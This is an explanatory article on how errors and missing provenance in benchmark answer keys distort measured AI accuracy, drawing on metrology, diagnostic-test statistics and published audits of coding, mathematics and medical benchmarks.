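# Building test sets with traceable ground truth for evaluating AI systems on real demand

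## What does it mean for a test answer to be traceable?

Developers and buyers judge AI systems largely by testing them. A test set is a collection of cases, each a request with the context needed to answer it, together with an answer key that records the correct answers. The system answers every case, a person or a program compares its answers with the key, and the share that match is the system's accuracy. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the US defence research agency DARPA adopted this format in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises had left its staff unsure whether the projects they funded were making progress. Researchers got a concrete problem and public data to build on, and DARPA scored their systems on unseen data. In MNIST, a well-known test set, each case is a small grey image of a handwritten digit, and the key records which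 digit it is. Current methods match that key about 99.87% of the time.

People in the field usually call the answer key "ground truth", but they use the term in two different ways. Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025), written by one of the company's engineers, describes ground truth as a set of "accurate, verified answers". The international standard for the field's vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines it as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real world. The second definition is safer because it leaves open whether the key is right. The difference hardly matters for handwritten digits, which almost anyone can read, but it matters a good deal when the question is whether a widow with a part-time job qualifies for housing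 support.

A system that is "90% accurate" on a test matched the answer key in 90% of the test cases. That figure doesn't measure whether the key is correct or how the system handles requests outside the test. Yet readers take it to mean that the system was right 90% of the time and that it will do as well on the requests it meets in service. Each of these inferences needs its own support.

### From the cases to the demand, and from the key to the truth

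An invented benefits office received 40,000 enquiries in one month and wants an AI assistant to answer them. 28,000 (70%) were routine questions about opening hours, payment dates or lost letters; 8,000 (20%) were about eligibility; 3,200 (8%) were about debts; and 800 (2%) came from people in urgent hardship. These requests, in these proportions, are the office's operational demand for the month.

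A test set can have a correct answer key and still not represent real demand. Suppose the supplier tests the assistant on 500 routine enquiries, all with correct recorded answers. The assistant gets 95% of routine enquiries right and 75% of everything else, so it scores 95% on the test. Over the whole month, it would correctly answer 26,600 of the 28,000 routine enquiries and 9,000 of the 12,000 others, or 89% of all 40,000. An office that trusted the test score would expect 2,000 wrong answers but get 4,400, and 3,000 of them would go to people asking about eligibility, debts or hardship.

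Now suppose the supplier draws 500 enquiries at random from all 40,000, but takes the recorded answers on eligibility from a leaflet printed before the income limit went up. Forty of those answers are refusals that should be approvals. The assistant learned from the same leaflet and repeats all forty errors. It also gets fifty other cases wrong. It therefore matches the answer key on 450 cases and scores 90%, but is right on only 410, or 82%. A rival assistant that makes the same fifty mistakes but applies the new limit is right on 450 cases and matches the key on 410, so the test ranks the worse assistant first. This time the cases represent the demand, but some answers in the key are wrong, as also happens in well-known published tests.

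Adding more cases fixes neither fault. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together enough to generalise from a test score: the test data are independent of the system (nobody trained it on them, for instance), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Under those conditions, the test error approximates the expected error, which is the average error over an unlimited supply of new cases. But each case is a request paired with its label, so a test of 500,000 enquiries marked against the old leaflet would estimate very precisely how often the assistant agrees with that leaflet, not how often it is correct.

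*New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its February 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI testing, makes a related distinction. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because the test questions are only a selection from that universe, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. This distinction improves on a bare percentage, but it would not reveal the problem at the benefits office. Questions similar to the 500 routine enquiries in the test are also routine enquiries, and 95% is the correct figure for those. Only someone who has looked at what the office receives can tell that the test draws on the wrong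 universe of questions.

The Microsoft account describes a test set whose answers are clearly better linked to their source data than its questions are to real demand. The team tied every answer to a database query and had subject-matter experts review the results. The questions came from a workshop where the experts, who were also intended users, wrote down on virtual sticky notes what they ask in their work. The team then deliberately chose a mix of typical, empty and extreme scenarios. This is a sensible way to find out what a system must cope with, but it doesn't show how often each kind of question comes up in a working week.

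### Traceability in the science of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a developed account of how a recorded value connects to something beyond itself. When a grocer's scale shows one kilogram, the customer relies on a series of comparisons. An inspector compared the scale with a weight, a laboratory compared that weight with a more accurate one, and so on up to a national standard. Each comparison is a calibration. According to *metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, a measurement result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty.

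The clause about uncertainty matters in practice. Possolo, Bruce and Watters mention the problem of small weights in *Metrological Traceability*, a set of questions and answers published by NIST. Before the redefinition of the kilogram approved in 2018, a laboratory needed several calibrations in a row to get from the one-kilogram prototype to a much smaller mass, and the uncertainty grew in proportion to the number of comparisons.

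They also hold that only a result can be traceable, not an instrument, a laboratory or an organisation, so "traceable to NIST" makes sense only as shorthand for a link to the standards that NIST maintains. Sending an instrument to NIST for calibration does not make its later readings traceable. To support a claim of traceability, the provider of a result has to state which property they measured, how, with what uncertainty, and against which reference as it stood at the time. The user then has to judge whether that support is good enough.

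### What carries over to a human decision

Much of this applies almost unchanged to a benefits decision. "Our experts validated the answer key" has the same defect as "our laboratory is traceable". Both describe an organisation, but a reader who wants to check the answer to enquiry 212 needs the grounds for that answer. JCGM also requires anyone who specifies a reference to include when it was used in the calibrations. Likewise, a recorded answer about eligibility needs to include the version of the rules that applied when the person asked, which would have shown at once that the leaflet was out of date.

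Accuracy is based on a count, so what Possolo and colleagues write about counting applies to it directly. A technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells has used two standards, the whole numbers and a definition of what a neutrophil looks like. Nearly all the content of the result lies in the definition, and Possolo and colleagues consider calling the 63 traceable to the number one as unproductive as writing 63 × 1 = 63. To count 90 correct answers out of 100, someone must likewise first define what a correct answer looks like and decide, for instance, whether "you may qualify, please apply" is correct for a person who plainly qualifies.

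The choice of categories can substantially change the reported accuracy. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is the product of human decisions about what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. The investigators then relabelled the same pixels in five coarser classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the classifier is for. Mission planners choosing a landing site for a rover might manage with five classes, or might need all 14.

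Metrologists have been extending traceability from quantities to categories. The definition of *examination traceability* from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, closely follows the one for measurements, with "examination" in place of "measurement". The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, on which voting opened in April 2026, includes a chapter on categorical properties. Possolo and colleagues accept that a classification can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, but never to the international system of units. For example, a laboratory establishes that the base at one position in a strand of DNA is adenine by comparing it with a standard for adenine.

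Benefits decisions have no equivalent of that standard. NPL, the UK's national metrology institute, is setting up a centre for AI measurement, but no institute keeps a standard correct decision that an office could use to calibrate its caseworkers. The nearest thing to a reference is the law together with the official guidance, which a person has to read and apply to the facts of a case. Two competent people may read them differently. A tribunal can overrule both people, but it rules only on the few cases that reach it.

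Uncertainty in a test answer also can't be calculated the way it can in measurement. Each calibration adds a quantified uncertainty, and these quantities can be combined, but nobody can put a comparable number on a caseworker's reading of the words "household income". A modest substitute is to grade confidence, as NIST does. When its staff identified a plant material as *Ginkgo biloba*, they graded their confidence on a four-step scale from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident", and NIST certifies an identity only at the top step. An answer key could include similar grades, though they would be about as reliable as the judgment of the people who assigned them.

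Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, distinguishes "data generation traceability", the documented connection between a result and the thing under study, from "numerical traceability", the connection to known reference quantities. Uher argues that metrology's framework fits psychology badly because it presupposes physical properties with invariant relations, such as those between voltage, current and resistance. The OIML Bulletin (2025), a journal of legal metrology, makes a similar distinction between "trackability", the possibility of reconstructing where data came from, and traceability proper, the relation to a primary reference through calibrations. A benefits office can have data generation traceability and trackability. JCGM acknowledges that "traceability" can also mean the history of a document or a sample, and recommends the full term "metrological traceability" wherever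 the two meanings might be confused.

Human judgments can therefore be traceable only in the looser sense, with an added requirement. A test answer is traceable when a reader can follow a record from it to named grounds and to the people who decided it. The office's version of the documented chain is a decision record, which stores where the case came from, who decided its answer, when, on what evidence and why.

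### Traceable, correct, agreed, reproducible

A traceable answer can be wrong. JCGM notes that the traceability of a measurement does not ensure "an absence of mistakes". A caseworker may cite a regulation and sign and date the decision, but still have misread the regulation. Because the record cites the regulation, a second person can read it and find the error.

Without a record of where a test answer came from, nobody can tell whether it is right by luck. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The labels derive from expert knowledge in a published field guide, but mushrooms of unknown edibility were labeled poisonous, and no one kept a record of which ones they were. Those mushrooms may all be poisonous, in which case every label is correct, but nobody can check this from the dataset.

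Agreement is also separate from traceability. Three caseworkers who all learned the job from the old leaflet will agree unanimously on the wrong income limit. Possolo and colleagues discuss the equivalent among laboratories that pool their results into a consensus value. The consensus is traceable if the individual results are, and if the study documented the evidence for each. Pooling untraceable results does not make the consensus traceable. A single caseworker's decision can be fully traceable even if no colleague has ever looked at it.

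Reproducibility, meaning that an answer comes out the same when someone repeats the procedure, also doesn't show that the answer is right. The Microsoft team could rerun its stored queries but still wanted expert review, because a well-built query returns misleading results if its author misunderstood the question. A program that uses the old income limit will refuse the same people every time. An answer can also be traceable without being reproducible. A caseworker may grant an urgent hardship payment after a careful, documented reading of the file, and a colleague with the same file may decline it. The first decision is still traceable, and anyone who follows the record will learn that it was a close call, which they couldn't learn from a bare "yes" in the answer key.

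## Why does an accuracy figure depend on knowing who decided the answers?

A supplier tells the benefits office that its assistant is 90% accurate. The supplier got that figure by counting matches with an answer key, so errors in the key can distort it. The size of the distortion depends on how many errors the key contains and how the assistant answered those cases. The assistant's answers to those cases are easy to overlook, and they are the main reason to ask who decided the answers in the key.

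### How far a wrong key can move a score

The system's true accuracy, A, is the share of test cases it answers correctly. Its measured accuracy, M, is the share on which it matches the answer key. The key error rate, e, is the share of cases whose recorded answer is wrong. We assume that each case has one correct answer.

Where the recorded answer is right, matching the key and being correct are the same thing, so those cases add equally to A and M. Any difference comes from the cases where the key is wrong. If the system answers such a case correctly, it loses a mark it deserved. If it repeats the key's mistake, it gains a mark it didn't deserve. If it makes some other mistake, it is wrong by either standard and nothing changes. Let c be the share of all test cases where the key is wrong and the system correct, and r the share where the system repeats the key's mistake. Then:

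M = A − c + r

Both c and r cover only items whose recorded answer is wrong, so their sum can't exceed e. The score is too low by e if c = e, and too high by e if r = e. Measured accuracy is therefore within e of true accuracy.

When a buyer compares two systems, these errors can raise one score and lower the other. The measured gap is the true gap plus (r − c) for the first system minus (r − c) for the second. Each (r − c) term lies between −e and e, so the measured gap can be off by up to 2e. The test marked against the old leaflet reached that limit. Forty of its 500 answers were wrong, so e was 8%. The assistant that had learned from the leaflet gained eight points and its rival lost eight, so a true deficit of eight points appeared as a lead of eight.

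*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a labelled e-commerce dataset in which an estimated 2.1% of labels are still wrong. It advises users to treat differences of a couple of points between systems as unresolved. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but in the worst case that error rate could shift the measured difference between two systems by 4.2 points.

Medical statisticians know this problem well because they usually have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls agreement with the older test "apparent" performance. In one example, the older test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test's true accuracy could then be anything from 80% to 100%, and Obradović proves that no narrower range is possible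 without further assumptions.

### One assistant, three scores

Suppose the office tests an assistant on 1,000 enquiries. The assistant is truly right on 900 of them, and 50 of the recorded answers are wrong, so A is 90% and e is 5%.

If all 50 wrong answers in the key fall on enquiries that the assistant answered correctly, the assistant matches the key on 850 enquiries and scores 85%. If the key's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, the assistant will be right on about 45 of those 50 enquiries and lose those marks. It then scores about 85.5% if its other five answers all differ from the key's, or about 86% if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", because two wrong answers to the same enquiry must then match. If the assistant repeats all 50 of the key's mistakes, it gains 50 marks and scores 95%.

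A flawless assistant would also score 95%, because it would lose a mark on each of the key's 50 wrong answers. The test therefore can't distinguish it from an assistant that misinforms one person in ten.

The usual margin of error accounts for chance in which cases were chosen, but it assumes the answer key is correct. For 950 matches in 1,000 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.5% to 96%, which excludes the true figure of 90%. Many developers don't report even a margin of error. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

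The key error rate is 5% in all three versions of the test, but the scores differ because the wrong answers came from different sources. If caseworkers occasionally slipped when writing the key, the assistant probably won't share their mistakes, and its score will be too low. If the people who wrote the key and the people who built the assistant relied on the same faulty source, the score will probably be too high. A reader who knows the key error rate but not who decided the answers can tell how far off the score could be, but not whether it is too high or too low.

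Knowing something about the source can narrow the range considerably. In Obradović's example, if the new test is more likely than not to repeat any error the older one makes, the possible range for its accuracy shrinks from 80–100% to 80–90%. This "tendency to wrongly agree" is a realistic assumption for some COVID-19 tests, because studies comparing two tests typically take swabs from the same place for both, and if a swab picks up no virus there, both tests are likely to miss the infection. BinaxNOW, a rapid test, missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test had found, according to the final results of the study behind its US authorisation. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm, Obradović puts the true share of missed infections between 20% and 23.9%.

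### When a similar model drafted the key

Something similar happens when developers have an AI model draft the answer key and then test a related model against it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same company. Two closely related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

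By the formula, a faulty key raises a model's score if, on the questions the key gets wrong, the model repeats the key's answer more often than it gives the correct one. If the model and the drafter give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, this happens once the model misses more than five-eighths of the questions the drafter failed. A weaker model related to the drafter will often pass that threshold, because a similar model has already failed these questions. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers as the key. Less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same company, and more accurate ones scored too low.

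A system can also learn an answer key's mistakes in training, even if people wrote the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in tests of reward models, which rate other models' answers. One highly ranked reward model matched 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Its very large mixture of public training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which from the model's answers alone.

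### Why the score doesn't reveal the key error rate

A system that is right 90% of the time scores 90% on a perfect key. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a flawless system could also score 90%, and so could a system that is right only 80% of the time. The tester has to account for three unknowns but observes only the score, M.

A second opinion isn't enough on its own either. Suppose two caseworkers independently mark each enquirer as eligible or not. There are four possible pairs of verdicts, but their shares add up to 100%, so the office learns only three independent numbers. It needs five: the share of enquirers who are truly eligible and, for each caseworker, the share of eligible people and the share of ineligible people they mark correctly. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the same count for two medical tests, and supplies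 the missing information by using prior information about at least two of the unknowns.

With three judges, the eight combinations of verdicts give seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the seven unknowns. But the calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, could defend this assumption because its three tests detect different things in the body. That defense isn't available for three caseworkers who all learned from the old leaflet, and the calculation would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

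Taking the majority answer as the truth has the same weakness. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) notes that majority voting always produces estimates that look correct, even when its assumptions are false, so users get no warning. A method that explicitly assumes independent errors will at least sometimes alert users by returning impossible values when that assumption is false.

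Obradović describes a regress in which researchers need a second reference to learn how accurate a reference test is, then a third to check the second. Doctors sometimes escape it by looking at a different kind of evidence, such as an autopsy or a patient's response to a specific treatment. A benefits office needs comparable evidence, which the grounds of a decision can provide.

### What a second person can do with the grounds

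Suppose the recorded answer to enquiry 212 is "refuse" and a second caseworker says "approve". The office knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which, and a third vote would only show which answer is more popular. But suppose the record also states that the first caseworker refused because the household's income was above the limit in the leaflet. The second caseworker can then settle the dispute by looking up the limit that applied on the day of the enquiry. The dispute also casts doubt on every other answer based on the leaflet.

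In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review doubtful answers in a test of whether a system can pick the right dictionary sense of a word. One sentence had church bells "calling the faithful to evensong", and the answer key gave "call" the sense it has in calling a meeting. All three lexicographers chose the sense of ordering or requesting someone to come. One explained that this sense takes a person as its object, whereas the other takes a meeting. A reader who has never met the lexicographer can check that reason against the sentence.

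Recording the grounds for an answer is useful even when nobody gave a second opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of more than 1,000 legal questions. A single specialist reviewed the questions in most areas of law, so there is no measure of agreement between reviewers. But every multiple-choice question has a documented legal basis that another lawyer can read, such as an article of a statute or a court ruling.

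If the grounds for each decision are on file, the office can estimate e. It draws 200 test cases at random, asks a second qualified person to check each decision against its grounds, and counts the failures. If ten fail, e is about 5%, though with a sample of that size it could plausibly be from 2.5% to 9%. A cautious reader would allow for nine percentage points either way in the accuracy figure.

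Naming the person who decided each answer also lets a checker see whether two matching answers were reached independently or one was copied from the other, and whether either person helped build the system under test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, reports that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data were made.

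### Rankings may survive a faulty key

Some users of a test only want to know which system is better, and an answer key with errors may be good enough for that. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) considers tests where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, and where the correct label is still the most common one for each true answer. If e is the share of wrong labels, the paper proves that, given unlimited cases, a perfect classifier gets the highest possible score, 1 − e, and any system whose score approaches 1 − e approaches perfection. In practice, when Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) corrected a well-known image test in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ranking of 34 models barely changed.

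The leaflet's errors don't meet Chen and colleagues' condition because they depended on the details of the case, affecting only people whose income lay between the old limit and the new one. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that a perfect system ranks first. Suppose an answer key wrongly records a refusal for a random 40% of the people who qualify and is right about everyone else. An assistant matches this key 60% of the time when it approves a qualifying person and 40% of the time when it refuses one, so each wrong refusal lowers its score by only a fifth of a mark on average. Each wrong approval lowers it by a full mark. An assistant that wrongly refuses four people in a hundred would therefore rank above one that wrongly approves one in a hundred.

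Rankings are also least reliable among the leading systems, where people care about them most. In the word-sense test, the best models cluster near 95%, and Philippov and colleagues point out that two models a fraction of a point apart can swap places because of errors in the test's labels.

The office needs more than a ranking of assistants, since it could also keep its caseworkers and buy none. On 40,000 enquiries a month, 95% accuracy means 2,000 wrong answers and 85% means 6,000. Correcting the answer key can change measured accuracy considerably. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that corrections raised the best model's score on a set of difficult images from 42.5% to 53.0%.

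### A traceable answer can still be wrong

This is true, and a record does not by itself lower e. A carefully made answer key with no documentation can be a better standard than a thoroughly documented one made carelessly, but an outsider would have only the supplier's word for that.

A harder objection is that a well-written reason may persuade the checker to accept a wrong answer. Experts also can't always state how they reached a judgment, so the recorded reason may be tidier than their actual thinking. The best protection is for the checker to decide the case before reading the record. The lexicographers in the word-sense project worked roughly this way, without seeing the existing label or one another's choices. They did see highlights on the senses that earlier annotators or automated systems had marked as plausible, and Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that these highlights may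 have influenced their choices.

### New experts could check the key without any record

This is the most serious objection, because fresh checks often work. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a check in which experts re-graded physics tests and sorted the apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and defects in the test. The three lexicographers changed 211 of the 363 labels they reviewed, without access to anyone's original reasoning.

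Such checks work best when the case contains everything needed to decide it. A physics problem should be solvable as written, and a lexicographer has the sentence and the definitions on the screen. But the answer to a benefits enquiry may depend on a payslip the person emailed later, or on a rule that has since changed. New experts who don't know this may reason soundly from different facts or rules.

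Some answers stay unresolved even after review. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a check of about 1,000 suspicious answers in cybersecurity tests, which confirmed 23.8% as wrong and left 9.1% uncertain. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts review images, the experts agreed on 77% before they conferred. For the rest, the reasons behind the original answer could be the best evidence available.

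To save money, both the cybersecurity and the word-sense projects selected answers for review where many models disagreed with the key. This method tends to miss the errors that inflate scores, because models that repeat the key's mistake agree with it. Neither project treats its results as an error rate for the whole test. When Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check randomly chosen images that their software had not flagged, their estimate of the share of wrong labels rose from 6% to about 20%.

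A proper fresh check therefore needs a random sample, qualified people, enough information to decide each case, and a record of the decisions. Philippov and colleagues kept each reviewer's choice and any reasons given, so a reader who doubts a label can examine it. Without such a record, anyone who doubted the accuracy figure would have to hire new experts.

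## How often are the recorded answers wrong?

Published audits of answer keys report very different error rates. The maintainers of one set of mathematics problems found errors in 42% of them, while a check of Taiwan's national examinations found two real contradictions among 31,312 groups of recurring questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites older estimates that lie in between, with an average of at least 3.3% wrong labels across ten common test sets and errors in an estimated 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions used to test language models. The keys differ in quality, but the figures also depend heavily on which cases the auditors checked and what they counted as an error.

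### What a random sample can show

Suppose a second caseworker checks 200 randomly drawn answers from the benefits office's key and finds six wrong. The best estimate of the key error rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different number, so the office also needs a range. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p that satisfies

|0.03 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200)

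The square root is the typical distance between the share of errors in a sample of 200 and the true rate p. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance of p. Solving for p with six errors in the sample gives a range of about 1.4% to 6.4%. If 6.4% of the key were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 13 errors on average, and six would be about the fewest we could plausibly expect by chance. If 1.4% were wrong, the average would be about three, and six would be about the most we could plausibly expect.

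Roughly halving the range's width takes four times as many checks. If the caseworker checked 800 answers and found 24 errors, the estimate would still be 3%, but the range would be 2.0% to 4.4%.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which answers were sampled. It is calculated as if the second caseworker were always right, but when errors are rare, even a careful checker's mistakes can outnumber them. A caseworker who catches every wrong answer but also rejects 2% of the correct ones would report about 3% errors in a key that has only 1%. The office can remove most of these false alarms by having a third person look at every rejected answer, but this won't catch any wrong answers that the caseworker accepted.

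*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit of this kind. The test has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy care, based on the hospital records of 976 patients. AI models did much of the construction, including extracting decision rules from textbooks and clinical guidelines. The rule that matched a patient's record determined the recorded answer, so every answer can be traced to a named rule. Three resident physicians who had not helped build the test then reviewed 100 questions drawn at random. Each physician saw the patient's record up to the moment of the decision and rated the recorded answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. By majority, they rated 96 answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain.

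Xiang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the answers are clearly wrong. The Wilson interval for one error in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so their estimate is reasonable, if slightly optimistic. Counting the three uncertain answers as errors would raise the rate to 4% and the interval to 1.6% to 9.8%. The physicians also saw the recorded answer while judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Even so, this is good evidence that the answer key is mostly correct, because the 100 questions came from the whole test and nobody picked them because their answers looked wrong or right.

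### When auditors check only the suspicious cases

Most of the high error rates come from audits that, like the cybersecurity and word-sense reviews, looked mainly at cases that already seemed suspicious. Two audits by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show the uses and limits of this approach.

Both concern tests of programming ability, where the answer key is a set of small checking programs rather than a list of answers. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes code to fix the bug or add the feature. The checking programs, which programmers also call tests, then run the code and accept or reject it. The key is wrong if they reject good code or accept bad code.

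SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems. OpenAI created it in 2024 from a larger collection, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved them over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified every fault they reported. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had serious faults.

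The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a checking program that required details the description didn't mention. One problem was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its checking program tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the checking programs tested for features beyond those described. The description of one mathematical problem covered a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three, and the checks covered all of them. Another 5.1% had other faults.

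The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The overall rate could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Their checks probably reject good code less often than those of the 138, since o3 solved these problems reliably, but they may still accept bad code.

The faults also lowered some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model correctly recalled that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. The code and release notes are public, and the model had evidently learned about them in training. When a checking program has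 a hidden requirement, a model that remembers the original fix is more likely to pass than one that works from the description.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks also come from real changes to software. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the models' attempts and the checking programs, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task,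 formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- checking programs that demand details the description doesn't specify
- descriptions that leave out requirements which the checks enforce and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer
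- checks that cover too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete work passes
- descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the checks

The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over checks that covered too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Such checks raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The engineers' total depended on how strictly they defined "broken". "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, but they counted only 249 as broken.

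The other 445 tasks weren't flagged and got no deeper review. Both percentages are calculated as if all of these tasks were sound, so any faults the filter missed would raise both figures. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would be about 40% instead of 34.1%. The filter was probably most likely to miss inadequate checks, because a model that passes one leaves no failure to investigate.

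A filter can miss many of the questions it is meant to remove. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a text-only test from Taiwan's national examination papers, so they had to remove questions that depended on a picture. A filter that searched for phrases such as "the figure below" removed 6,113 questions, and they considered the problem solved. Later they noticed remaining questions that asked, for example, about the muscle marked with an asterisk. They rechecked all 148 subjects and withdrew another 2,180 questions, most of them because they referred to a missing figure. Huang and colleagues point out that they could find questions the filter had wrongly deleted by looking through its deletions, but nothing marked the questions it had missed.

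The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases as well, as Northcutt and colleagues did with their images. Suppose the benefits office has a key of 1,000 answers and a filter flags 150 of them. A caseworker checks all 150 and finds 30 errors. That is 20% of the flagged answers and 3% of the whole key, but the key error rate also includes any errors among the 850 unflagged answers. The caseworker checks 200 of those at random and finds four errors, a rate of 2%. That suggests about 17 errors among all 850, for an estimated total of 47 and a key error rate of 4.7%.

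The filter was still worth using. It led the caseworker to 30 errors in 150 checks, while 150 random checks would have found about seven. Checking the suspicious answers first is therefore a good way to repair an answer key, but a buyer needs the other 200 checks to judge how far to trust an accuracy figure.

### What counts as an error

The highest figure comes from FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so checking the answers is slow. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reviewed it in 2026 with the help of AI. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the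 June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That share is larger than the one in May, so the later work must have found errors that the AI-assisted review missed or counted some that were not fatal.

This review covered the whole test, so 42% is a share of all the problems. It may not be the share with wrong recorded answers, because Epoch AI lists how many problems it corrected without separating wrong answers from badly stated questions. If a question omits a condition, the recorded answer may be right for the problem its author intended but wrong for the problem as written. A model loses the mark either way, but the repair is different. Epoch AI has since begun a wider benchmark auditing initiative, which Stewart mentions in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

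The November 2026 audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal separates the types of fault. They first tested twelve language models on 3,076 questions from four medical test sets, drawn from licensing exams, entrance exams, exam preparation and research abstracts. They then chose 612 questions for the audit: all 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, all 107 that every model got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from the 1,448 that every model got right. The auditor, an AI model called Claude Opus 5.5, received the questions in mixed order, without the tested models' answers, and chose its own answer to each before rating the recorded one. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, re-examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

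| Questions | Checked | Key wrong | Key outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flagged answers were simply wrong or outdated, which is 0.8% of the 3,076 questions, compared with 4.1% for all 125. For the other 100, the auditor thought that a different option was just as good, or that the question was too unclear or defective to have one right answer. Some of these questions had damaged text. Others depended on whether a cautious research finding amounts to "yes" or "maybe". A model that loses a mark on one of these 100 questions hasn't clearly made a mistake, though it would be too strong to call the recorded answer wrong. If an audit's results are given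 as a single error rate, the report should state which of these faults the rate includes.

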